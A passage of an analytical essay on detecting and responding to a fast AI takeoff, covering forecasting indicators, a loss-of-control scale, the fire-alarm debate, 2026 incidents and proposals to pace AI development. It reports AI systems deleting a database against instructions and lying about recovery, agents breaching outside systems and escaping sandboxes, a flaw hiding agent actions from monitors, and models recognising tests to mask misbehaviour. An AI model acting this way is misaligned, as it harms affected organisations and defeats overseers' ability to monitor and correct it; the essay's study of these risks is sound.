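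Naam's conclusion about the loop survives these replies better than his reading of the rate does. If outside inputs keep growing as before and each 1% of progress brings a further k% through AI's help with research, the pace of progress settles at

1 / (1 − k)

times what it would be without that help. Progress keeps accelerating by itself only when k reaches one. If the loop has to be five to ten times as strong, k is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI should have raised the pace by 11 to 25%. If AI has raised it by about 80%, which is roughly what METR's central guesses imply, k is about 0.44. The rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, a little under 0.6, would imply a pace nearly two and a half times as fast. These calculations treat k as constant and ignore delays, so they are only good for comparing orders of magnitude. But they suggest that the loop is stronger than Naam thinks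 and still short of sustaining itself.

If the pace stayed at twice the old one, k would have stopped at about one half. A rise to three times the old pace would mean k had reached two thirds, and a rise to five times would mean it had reached 0.8. Because the pace climbs so steeply as k approaches one, the time to react would be shortest near the end.

### Forecasters' markers

Forecasters can also write down in advance what a takeoff would look like and then compare it with events. The AI Futures Project did this in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI companies automate their own research and build superhuman AI within a few years. This method has an advantage over looking for signs afterwards because the dates are fixed before anybody knows what will happen.

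Readers have nevertheless reached opposite conclusions from the same scenario. Mowshowitz thinks METR's doubling of pace is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam compares the scenario's figure for July 2026, an 80% horizon of about 11 hours, with the 15 minutes from OpenAI's data and concludes that reality is behind by a factor of 44, though he acknowledges that he is comparing different kinds of task. By his own conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-6 Astra would have a horizon of about 11 hours on METR's kind of task, which is close to the scenario. The scenario's authors say that events are following it more closely than they expected.

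Most early markers in such a scenario are weak evidence for it, because much of what it predicts early on would also happen in other futures. Suppose a marker, such as wide use of coding agents, has an 80% chance of appearing if the scenario is right and a 70% chance if it is wrong. Someone who thought the scenario had a 50% chance of being right would raise that to 53% after seeing the marker. Seeing ten independent markers of this kind would raise it to 79%, but markers that all depend on the same improvement in coding are far from independent.

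Changes in forecasts are not independent evidence either. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz describes how the AI Futures Project and others revised their forecasts after METR's November report. Christiano, long the best-known defender of a slow takeoff, now considers it possible that AI systems will take over within six to twelve months, and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz puts the chance of superintelligence that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat below one half. He thinks many of the revisions only correct an earlier failure to believe what the companies had been saying. Someone who had already taken METR's figures into account should not count the forecasters' reaction as further evidence.

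### Signs of losing control

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has adapted a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) distinguishes an indicator, which is a behaviour that would signal progress towards loss of control, from an indication, which is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. When the indicators are chosen beforehand, analysts know what to collect and organisations can agree on a response before they need one.

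Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation and gradual drift in behaviour. Goal misgeneralisation means a system has learned a goal that fits its training but not the intention behind it. For instance, a chatbot trained for high satisfaction ratings might learn to agree with users even when they are dangerously wrong. The institute combines the evidence into a scale.

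| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents with a consistent pattern across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms have failed and corrections do not work |

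The scale is hard to apply when an incident meets only some of a level's conditions. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in this behaviour. With these three indicators, concealment and measurable harm, the case meets every condition for level 4 except that such incidents be widespread. If one condition is enough, this minor accident put the world at level 4, but if all are necessary, the case belongs at level 2.

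The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 is hard to place on the scale because it began in a test environment, which suggests level 1, but ended in an outside company's systems, which suggests a higher level. The scale separates testing from real use, and that works only if tests stay contained.

Incident counts also need a denominator. If people give AI agents three times as many tasks this year as last, the number of incidents will triple even if the systems behave as before. A rate per million tasks would distinguish worse behaviour from wider use, but only the companies know how many tasks there are.

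Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually. Levels 2 to 4 of their scale, which describe increasing trouble in products that people use, depend on that expectation. A system that its developer used only internally and that hid its intentions could go straight from level 1 to level 5, so a low level on the scale is weak evidence against a sudden takeoff.

### Self-reports, test ceilings and models that recognise tests

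Staff estimates of how much AI raises their productivity vary far more than the progress they are supposed to explain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The pace of progress had only about doubled. The estimates came from informal polls and interviews. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and its wording, and because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

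Accurate survey answers about one task can still be misleading about research as a whole. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view that some of his colleagues reject, argues that if coding takes half of a researcher's week and other work does not speed up, making coding instantaneous can at most double the number of finished projects. A company whose code output has grown many times over therefore either has found ways around the other work or is producing a lot of code that adds little.

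Benchmarks have the opposite fault, because their scores stop rising while capability continues to rise. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 455* that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of real software problems, went from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% with Claude Mythos Preview. Near the top, mistakes in the test itself determine the score. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the ceiling on all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability by early 2026. Scores are also misleading as they approach the ceiling. A model that starts at 50% and halves its errors every year gains 25 points in the first year, 12.5 in the second and about six in the third, so its progress appears to be slowing.

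OpenAI has proposed a measure that avoids this problem: perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. In late November, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*, the company published how its models' perplexity had improved over time and asked other developers to do the same. A model with a perplexity of eight is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely fragments, so lower is better. Perplexity changes smoothly, and no one has to write new test questions. But it is measured before the training that turns a model into a reasoner or an agent, so it could miss much of what has recently made models useful for research.

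Another weakness of behavioural tests is that leading models increasingly recognise them. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it believes nobody is testing it, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%. If the next version recognises 95%, the measured rate drops to 0.5%, although its behaviour in real use has not changed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments in which safety training sometimes made models with a hidden flaw better at recognising tests and hiding the flaw. A fall in measured misbehaviour could therefore mean either that models are behaving better or that they are recognising more tests, and the test results alone cannot show which.

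### The indicators compared

Nobody has observed a takeoff, so the lead times in the table are rough judgements. No indicator is at once early, good at telling the two scenarios apart, and based on public data. The most promising combination is a measure of the pace of research inside AI companies alongside the economic figures, but only the companies have the research data.

| Indicator | Lead time | Discriminating power | Public availability |
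|---|---|---|---|
| Output and productivity growth | Perhaps years before a visible takeoff, none before a sudden one | Weak while calm, strong in a boom | Full, with a delay |
| Real interest rates | Possibly years, if investors foresee a takeoff | Weak | Full |
| Capital's share of spending on electronics | Years before a takeoff that depends on physical production | Fairly strong if it rises | Full, with a delay |
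| Revenue of AI companies | Possibly years | Moderate | Partial |
| Share of research that AI leads | Perhaps a year | Weak alone, better beside calm economic figures | Only what companies publish |
| Pace of progress inside companies | Months to a year or more | Weak alone, better beside calm economic figures | Headline figures, with most evidence redacted |
| Real research tasks that AI completes unaided | Unknown | Weak | Occasional company reports |
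| Markers from a scenario | Months to years | Weak | Mostly full |
| Loss-of-control incidents | Unknown, possibly none before a sudden takeoff | Weak while few, moderate if they spread | Partial, mainly incidents in real use |

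## Whether visible warnings lead to a response

Many people think a visible takeoff would be safer than a sudden one, because weaker AI would cause trouble first and institutions would respond to it. That requires people to notice the effects, recognise them as warnings of something worse, agree that somebody must act, respond in time, and choose measures that work.

A warning leads to an effective response only if all five steps succeed. If each step has an 80% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, the chance of an effective response is 33% (0.8⁵). If agreement has a 40% chance and the other steps stay at 80%, the figure drops to 16%.

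However, a visible takeoff should bring several warnings. If three warnings were independent and each had a 33% chance of leading to an effective response, the chance of at least one such response would be 70%. But warnings are probably not independent, since a government that ignored one for political reasons is likely to have the same reasons to ignore the next.

### The fire-alarm argument

In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no sign of approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) will make people agree that the time to act has come. He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Five of eight groups of three never reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Of the students who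 were alone, 75% responded, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

Yudkowsky attributes this to people not wanting to look panicky. Each tries to seem calm while checking on the others, sees only calm faces, and stays seated. A fire alarm changes this even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. Everyone hears it and knows everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

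He expects AI to produce many warning signs but none that serves as an alarm, because people will always be able to explain the signs away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess takes less general intelligence than many had thought. AI's first impressive feats tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so a sceptic who dismisses them will often be partly right.

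Even the inventors may not see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project know even less. They tend to judge how close a breakthrough is by how hard the work feels with current tools, which is a poor guide because work at the frontier always feels hard.

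At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He also cites a survey of 352 researchers. Those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of this within 44 years, while those asked when machines could take over every occupation gave 121 years. Yudkowsky concludes that such forecasts are based more on what sounds respectable than on any model of progress.

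Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* had a less damning explanation for the survey results. The researchers who were asked about occupations had first estimated dates for several particular jobs, so they may have given a later final date to be consistent. Another commenter compared forecasting to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one. Before every roll, including the last, the player rightly expects to need 20 more. A forecast that stays at "decades away" until the end may therefore be rational, but it is useless as a warning.

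Yudkowsky predicted that, until very near the end, people would stay roughly as unsure about AGI as they were in 2017. Forecasts have since moved a great deal. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with talk of an "AGI era", and Christiano now considers an AI takeover possible within a year. Yudkowsky could answer that this means the end is near, but nobody can check that yet.

He was right that disagreement would persist, although it is now less about whether powerful AI is close and more about whether it is an emergency. According to the Brazilian magazine Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, President Trump called AI a "superintelligence" at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026. He described it as almost entirely positive and said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it.

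Yudkowsky's most pessimistic claim, which he calls the law of continued failure, is that an institution competent enough to respond well to a disaster would usually have been competent enough to avoid the mistake beforehand. If a country used nine-digit numbers as the passwords for all its bank accounts, he would not expect it to fix the problem after thieves published a hundred million of them. This is too strong as a general law, since institutions do sometimes learn from failure, but it is a good reason to doubt anyone who wants to act later and has no plan. Yudkowsky thinks people who prefer to wait should write down what they would do and when, and revise the plan every six months.

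### Acting without an alarm

Grace (2021) replies that even fire alarms don't work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people who sat with actors stayed in the room while a fire alarm rang. In 1979 a fire at a Woolworths store in Britain killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

Grace thinks people usually escape danger in a messier way. Evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people speak up early despite the embarrassment, which makes it easier for others to follow. Fear of looking foolish slows this process but doesn't stop it. On her account, people can join at any point as concern rises, so they don't have to choose between acting alone now and waiting for a sign that never comes.

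Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned in 1974 that chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone. The United States banned most spray cans containing them in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals worldwide, in 1987. The treaty worked even though no single event had persuaded everybody. But it came 13 years after the original warning, which is longer than most of the AI takeoffs that forecasters now discuss would last.

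So Grace seems right that people can act without an alarm, while Yudkowsky's argument remains strong where time is short. Grace also suggests a way to speed up the response, since an alarm may help people mainly by giving them something objective to cite, rather than their own judgement, when they defend their caution. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay says people leave when an alarm rings because teachers drilled them as children. Governments could likewise choose a measurable threshold in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and rehearse what they will do when AI reaches it.

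The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, is close to what Grace and the commenter have in mind. But when the best estimate was just below a doubling, Anthropic and METR interpreted it differently. An alarm has to leave less room for disagreement, and someone other than the company probably has to decide when to sound it.

### What COVID-19 shows

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, used the pandemic to test the optimistic view of slow takeoff. People who prefer a slow takeoff expect institutions to learn from earlier problems, act on warning signs and reach agreement in time. Governments had all three opportunities during COVID-19, and most missed them.

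Institutions had experience with SARS, a disease related to Covid-19, but its lessons did not carry over well to a virus that spread from people without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month of warning while the epidemic spread in China, and most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. As late as March 2020, many people still called the threat overblown. People who urged early action risked looking hysterical, while dismissing the danger seemed prudent. Krakovna expects the same with AI, where the danger is less tangible. She doubts that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve first.

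Critics of the comparison replied that the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff. In early 2020, cases in many Western countries doubled about every three days, so a month of warning covered ten doublings. If AI capability doubles every 3.6 months, ten doublings take three years. Governments would have far more time to hold meetings, change their minds and correct bad policies.

That objection holds for the spring of 2020 but not for the years before it, when experts had already warned about coronaviruses and stockpiling masks was cheap. The failure to prepare in those years is a better, and discouraging, parallel for a slow takeoff.

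The critics also argued that many problems in the pandemic were new, so the failures should not count as evidence of general incompetence. But some of the worst failures involved simple problems. American regulators held up testing, and several governments waited weeks to impose lockdowns even though basic arithmetic showed that every few days mattered. Another argument for optimism is that many decisions about AI would be made by specialists at AI companies, who understand the technology better than most politicians understood epidemics, although they also have more to gain from carrying on despite warnings.

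AI is harder to guard against than a pandemic in one respect. New Zealand could protect its people for many months by closing its border, whatever other countries did. A country with strict AI rules has no comparable defence against a dangerous system built elsewhere, so its safety depends more on the least careful developer than on the average one.

Krakovna later added mixed evidence to her case. The British government delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant, partly because it did not want to cancel Christmas. Britain and Canada banned travel to keep out the Omicron variant when it was already spreading in both countries. But governments generally acted faster against Omicron than against the original virus, and she took this as a sign that institutions can improve with practice, at least on warnings that resemble earlier ones. That counts against the law of continued failure. It also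 suggests that small AI disasters could help institutions prepare for larger ones, provided that the larger ones are similar.

A later essay, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, looks at the whole pandemic and predicts a middling response to AI, with partial solutions, a lot of misinformation and partisan conflict. It argues that people worried about AI pay too much attention to the worst outcomes. One reader objected that the middling outcome might itself be extinction. They disagree about how much failure is tolerable. A policy that prevents 70% of deaths from a virus is a great success. But if five AI systems attempt to take over and safeguards have a 70% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance of stopping all five is only 17%.

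Both sides can also cite the emergency laws of March 2020, which passed within days once politicians agreed. The pandemic is therefore stronger evidence that politicians are slow to agree than that governments cannot act.

### When every step looks small

A gradual takeoff might even be more dangerous than a sudden one. Suppose a regulator requires a full review of any model at least twice as capable as the one before it, and a company releases 20 models, each 10% more capable than the last. No release triggers a review, yet the final model is 6.7 times as capable as the one the company started from. If the rule compared each model with the last one the regulator reviewed, the eighth release would trigger it.

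Better drafting solves that problem but does not stop people from getting used to the risk. Each release that passes without a disaster makes warnings sound more alarmist, although 20 harmless models are weak evidence about the 21st if the danger begins only above a certain level of capability. Meanwhile, offices and hospitals come to depend on AI, which makes it harder to control, as Collingridge warned.

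People often examine one big step more carefully than a series of small ones. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Before starting its largest collider, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had scientists examine whether the machine could destroy the Earth. Both projects had an obvious point at which someone could still call them off, and a gradual AI takeoff may have no such point. A gradual takeoff may also leave several developers at similar stages of progress, so that a careful one has little lead over a careless rival.

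The case for small steps is that they let engineers learn from trial and error. A model that differs only slightly from its predecessor is less likely to do something entirely unexpected, and developers can study a weak system's failures while they are still harmless. For example, if a takeoff consists of 100 steps and each has a 1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 63%. If engineers learn enough from each step to cut the next step's risk by 5%, the total falls to about 18%.

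Whether people would learn that much depends on how far the lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. Developers will probably learn a lot from visible mistakes, such as deleting a database. But Yudkowsky fears that a system may behave well only while it is too weak to do anything else, in which case they would learn the wrong lesson. People also check a tool less as they come to trust it. Hardly anyone checks a calculator's sums by hand, for example.

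### Sputnik and the direction of a response

The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, shows that a warning can produce a fast response aimed at speeding up technological development. The Soviet Union launched it on 4 October 1957. Most Americans had been vaguely aware of Soviet progress in bombs and missiles but were not much alarmed until the satellite passed overhead. Congress created the space agency NASA in July 1958 and passed the National Defense Education Act that September, 11 months after the launch. By 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, had tripled.

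People noticed Sputnik, read it as a warning, agreed on what it meant and acted, all within a year. They agreed that the United States was falling behind, so they tried to catch up. An AI warning could easily have the same effect, especially if it showed that a rival country's systems were more capable than anyone had thought. Governments would then respond quickly, but their response would make the takeoff faster.

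American policy in November 2026 partly fit this pattern. On 16 November, amid a scandal over alleged smuggling of AI chips to China, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that tightened export controls and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The government can evidently impose binding AI rules quickly when it sees a threat to its lead over China. Supporters would add that a larger lead gives American companies more room for caution, but this helps only if the companies use the lead to be more cautious.

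### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI systems caused several incidents of the kind expected in a visible takeoff. The best known, the attack on Hugging Face, took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face warned the public four days before OpenAI knew it had an incident to report.

An earlier intrusion took much longer to come to light. In June, OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but notice came only in September, 84 days later. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 70% in that time. Anthropic was slow too. According to the news agency Anadolu, it disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The earliest case dated from April.

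On 20 September an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so the pause must have begun on the day of the incident.

| Incident | Date of the event | Came to notice | Interval |
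|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | Public on 16 July, traced to OpenAI's agents on 20 July | 3 days after it ended, then 4 more |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's test incidents | From April | Public on 30 July | At least 3 months for the earliest |
| OpenAI model reaches the internet | 20 September | 20 September | Less than a day |

Detection at OpenAI apparently improved between June and September, much as governments acted faster against Omicron than against the first wave. But the table covers only four incidents and leaves out any that nobody has noticed. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since the July breach. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).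 The breach was a serious warning that probably helped to uncover many smaller ones.

### How the companies responded

Both companies treated the incidents as warnings and paused some of their work. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety. The report came 29 days after OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents. The pause in training its latest models for deployment lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

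That is much faster than ordinary legislation. But 23 days after OpenAI started its largest run, another of its models reached the internet. The August measures may have limited the damage, since the September incident was smaller and the company caught it quickly, but they had not blocked every route to the internet.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They succeeded in several ways, through previously unknown flaws that the company says it fixed before it resumed training with internet access blocked. It also says the exercise found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether it found routes that were harder to exploit.

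One flaw was in a widely used data-compression tool. Its developers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February, but they did not release a new version because nobody knew then that it was a security problem. Users therefore remained unprotected for months after the fix was written.

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether OpenAI's repairs are good enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in the company's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. On 23 October the public learned that training had resumed 22 days earlier.

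The pauses are also weak evidence that companies would stop for longer. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a company that halts for 11 days loses about 7% of growth, even if all its other work stops too. A company that halted for six months would lose more than two thirds of the progress it would otherwise have made by then, and its competitors could keep working.

### How governments responded

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord came 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, which is quick for a government. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

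In the same week, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Such a channel might be valuable. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

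Setting up the channel has taken longer than agreeing to it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defines an incident and who staffs each end of the channel. On 19 November, almost eight weeks after the agreement, Veja still expected the details in the coming days.

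At their Shenzhen meeting, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, did agree that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent counted this among the trip's main achievements. The agreement could matter a great deal in a crisis, but it would not have prevented any of the incidents in the table, because no general or minister had ordered them.

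There is little agreement on the wider danger. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump said in Shenzhen that he and Xi both want regulation, according to a Fox News report that Mint cites. But he also told the other leaders there that he would not permit measures to control and suffocate AI. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

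None of these government responses legally requires AI developers to prevent such incidents. That proves little by itself, because four months is too short for ordinary legislation. If a legislature had introduced a bill on 16 July 2026 and moved as fast as California did with SB 53, its requirements would take effect in July 2027. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, capability would by then be about ten times what it was when Hugging Face reported the attack. Legislatures can pass emergency laws much faster, but only with the kind of agreement that was missing in November 2026.

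## Ways to gain time

If AI capability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 100-fold during a 24-month institutional response. Halving the pace of AI would reduce that to tenfold, and so would finishing the response in 12 months. Slowing AI also delays its benefits, but it gives safety researchers more time, which a faster legislature does not.

### A speed limit in theory

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who has to control a company that knows more about a technology than the regulator does and cares less about its harms. In each period of the model, the company decides how far to scale the technology up, by developing it further or deploying it more widely. It can never scale back. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which at the start. People find out partly by scaling it up and partly by waiting, since some side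 effects take time to appear.

Suppose a technology at full scale benefits society by 10 units a year if it is safe and harms it by 30 units a year if it is dangerous. The chance that it is dangerous is 20%, and waiting a year would reveal whether it is. Scaling up at once has an expected value of 2 a year, or 4 over two years. Waiting a year and then scaling up only if the technology is safe has an expected value of 8 over the same period. But a company that receives the full benefit and bears only a third of the harm expects 12 from scaling up at once and 8 from waiting, so it will not wait unless someone forces it to.

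The regulator uses an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period. The company pays nothing below the cap and may not go above it. The regulator sets the caps by working out how it would scale the technology if it made every decision itself, and revises them as it learns more.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows and however strongly it favours risk. If the company knows nothing that the regulator does not, no policy can beat the regulator's own plan. If the company knows more and stays below the limit, it has learned something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping. Because the company favours risk more than society does, any delay worthwhile for the company is also worthwhile for society.

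Their other theorem is about whether the regulator would keep to the policy. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then of the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator never has reason to replace. Adding a reward for reaching the limit might look just as good at first, but the regulator would later do better to drop the reward, because it discourages the company from stopping early. Both results still hold if time also makes a harmful technology safer, for instance because researchers develop safeguards.

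Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how anyone would monitor and enforce them. Their model also has only one company. If there were several, a company that learned something worrying might scale up anyway because it expected a rival to, and its private knowledge would then no longer protect society.

Waiting is not always worthwhile, either. In the example above, it makes sense only if the chance of danger is more than one in seven. If nobody learned anything during the year, society would lose a year's gains. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo thought AI might still be some distance from needing any such policy, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. The attack on Hugging Face came less than six weeks later, although it did little economic damage.

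### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to prepare for slowing automated AI research, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. In their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", they asked for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but not for an immediate slowdown. The AI Futures Project, which quotes this request in *How to pace the US frontier*, takes pacing to mean controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. It thinks the United States might do well to begin with domestic rules instead of waiting for a treaty.

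Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and proposed an actual slowdown in three steps:

- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Some bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks.
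- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because the law makes some agreements between competitors difficult.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once, and OpenAI followed.

Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time to make AI systems safer. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones.

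If the critical level is 12 months away at the present pace, halving the pace would gain a year, and cutting it to a third would gain two. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled since October 2025, so halving it would only restore the earlier pace. An extra year is as long as California needed for SB 53, but little more than a quarter of the 44 months the EU needed.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines possible legislation. Its most specific element is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14. Anthropic's commitment covers only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, so its staff can study the new model during the wait (reproduced in Reece, *Today's AI safety posts*, 2026).

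A waiting period sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations of AI a year, and a 90-day wait only four. At present the shorter wait has little effect. If a generation takes three months, it lengthens the cycle by about 15%, and older models can continue doing research during the wait. The wait would matter much more if the cycle shrank to a month. But no waiting period limits how much each generation improves, and a company might avoid the wait by updating an existing model instead of training what it calls a new one.

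Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay let the company move staff to security work and helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count does not show how serious the issues were, but it suggests that a company can make good use of a few extra weeks.

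### Rivals, verification and lost benefits

A company or country that slows down alone may lose its lead. If American companies worked at half speed for a year while Chinese companies kept their pace, the Americans would lose six months of their lead. The blogger Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Beijing was not keen either and dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook".

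Amodei proposes holding China back through restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protection against the theft and copying of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures would give American companies room to slow down, but also make it harder to persuade China to join an agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, so the risk from moderate caution is manageable. If he is right, competition with China is a good reason to reject a long unilateral halt, but not a delay of weeks.

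Verification is the harder problem. In June, Anthropic suggested agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for slowing or pausing AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that such a pause would need all the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way for them to prove compliance. Checking compliance would be more difficult than counting missiles because inspectors cannot tell from outside whether a data centre is being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.

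Evaluators inside the company could see the difference if they had full access. Mowshowitz finds that companies have not quite given them that access, because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that companies could write risk reports that satisfy a law without revealing much. Anthropic already has one safety framework for SB 53 and another of its own.

Slowing AI would also lead to deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a slowdown delayed a cure by a year, the people it would have saved that year would die. This is a strong objection to halting AI altogether, but a weaker one to a waiting period for AI research, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models.

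Elon Musk suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public even if research did not slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This might prevent some misuse, but capability would keep growing where outsiders could not see it, which would make a sudden takeoff more likely.

Others think Amodei's plan is much too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban would avoid choosing the right speed, but it would need the same verification and give up more of the benefits.

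### Rules that act at a threshold

Legislators can also agree and decide in advance by writing a rule that takes effect when an indicator crosses a stated threshold, which leaves only detection and implementation for later.

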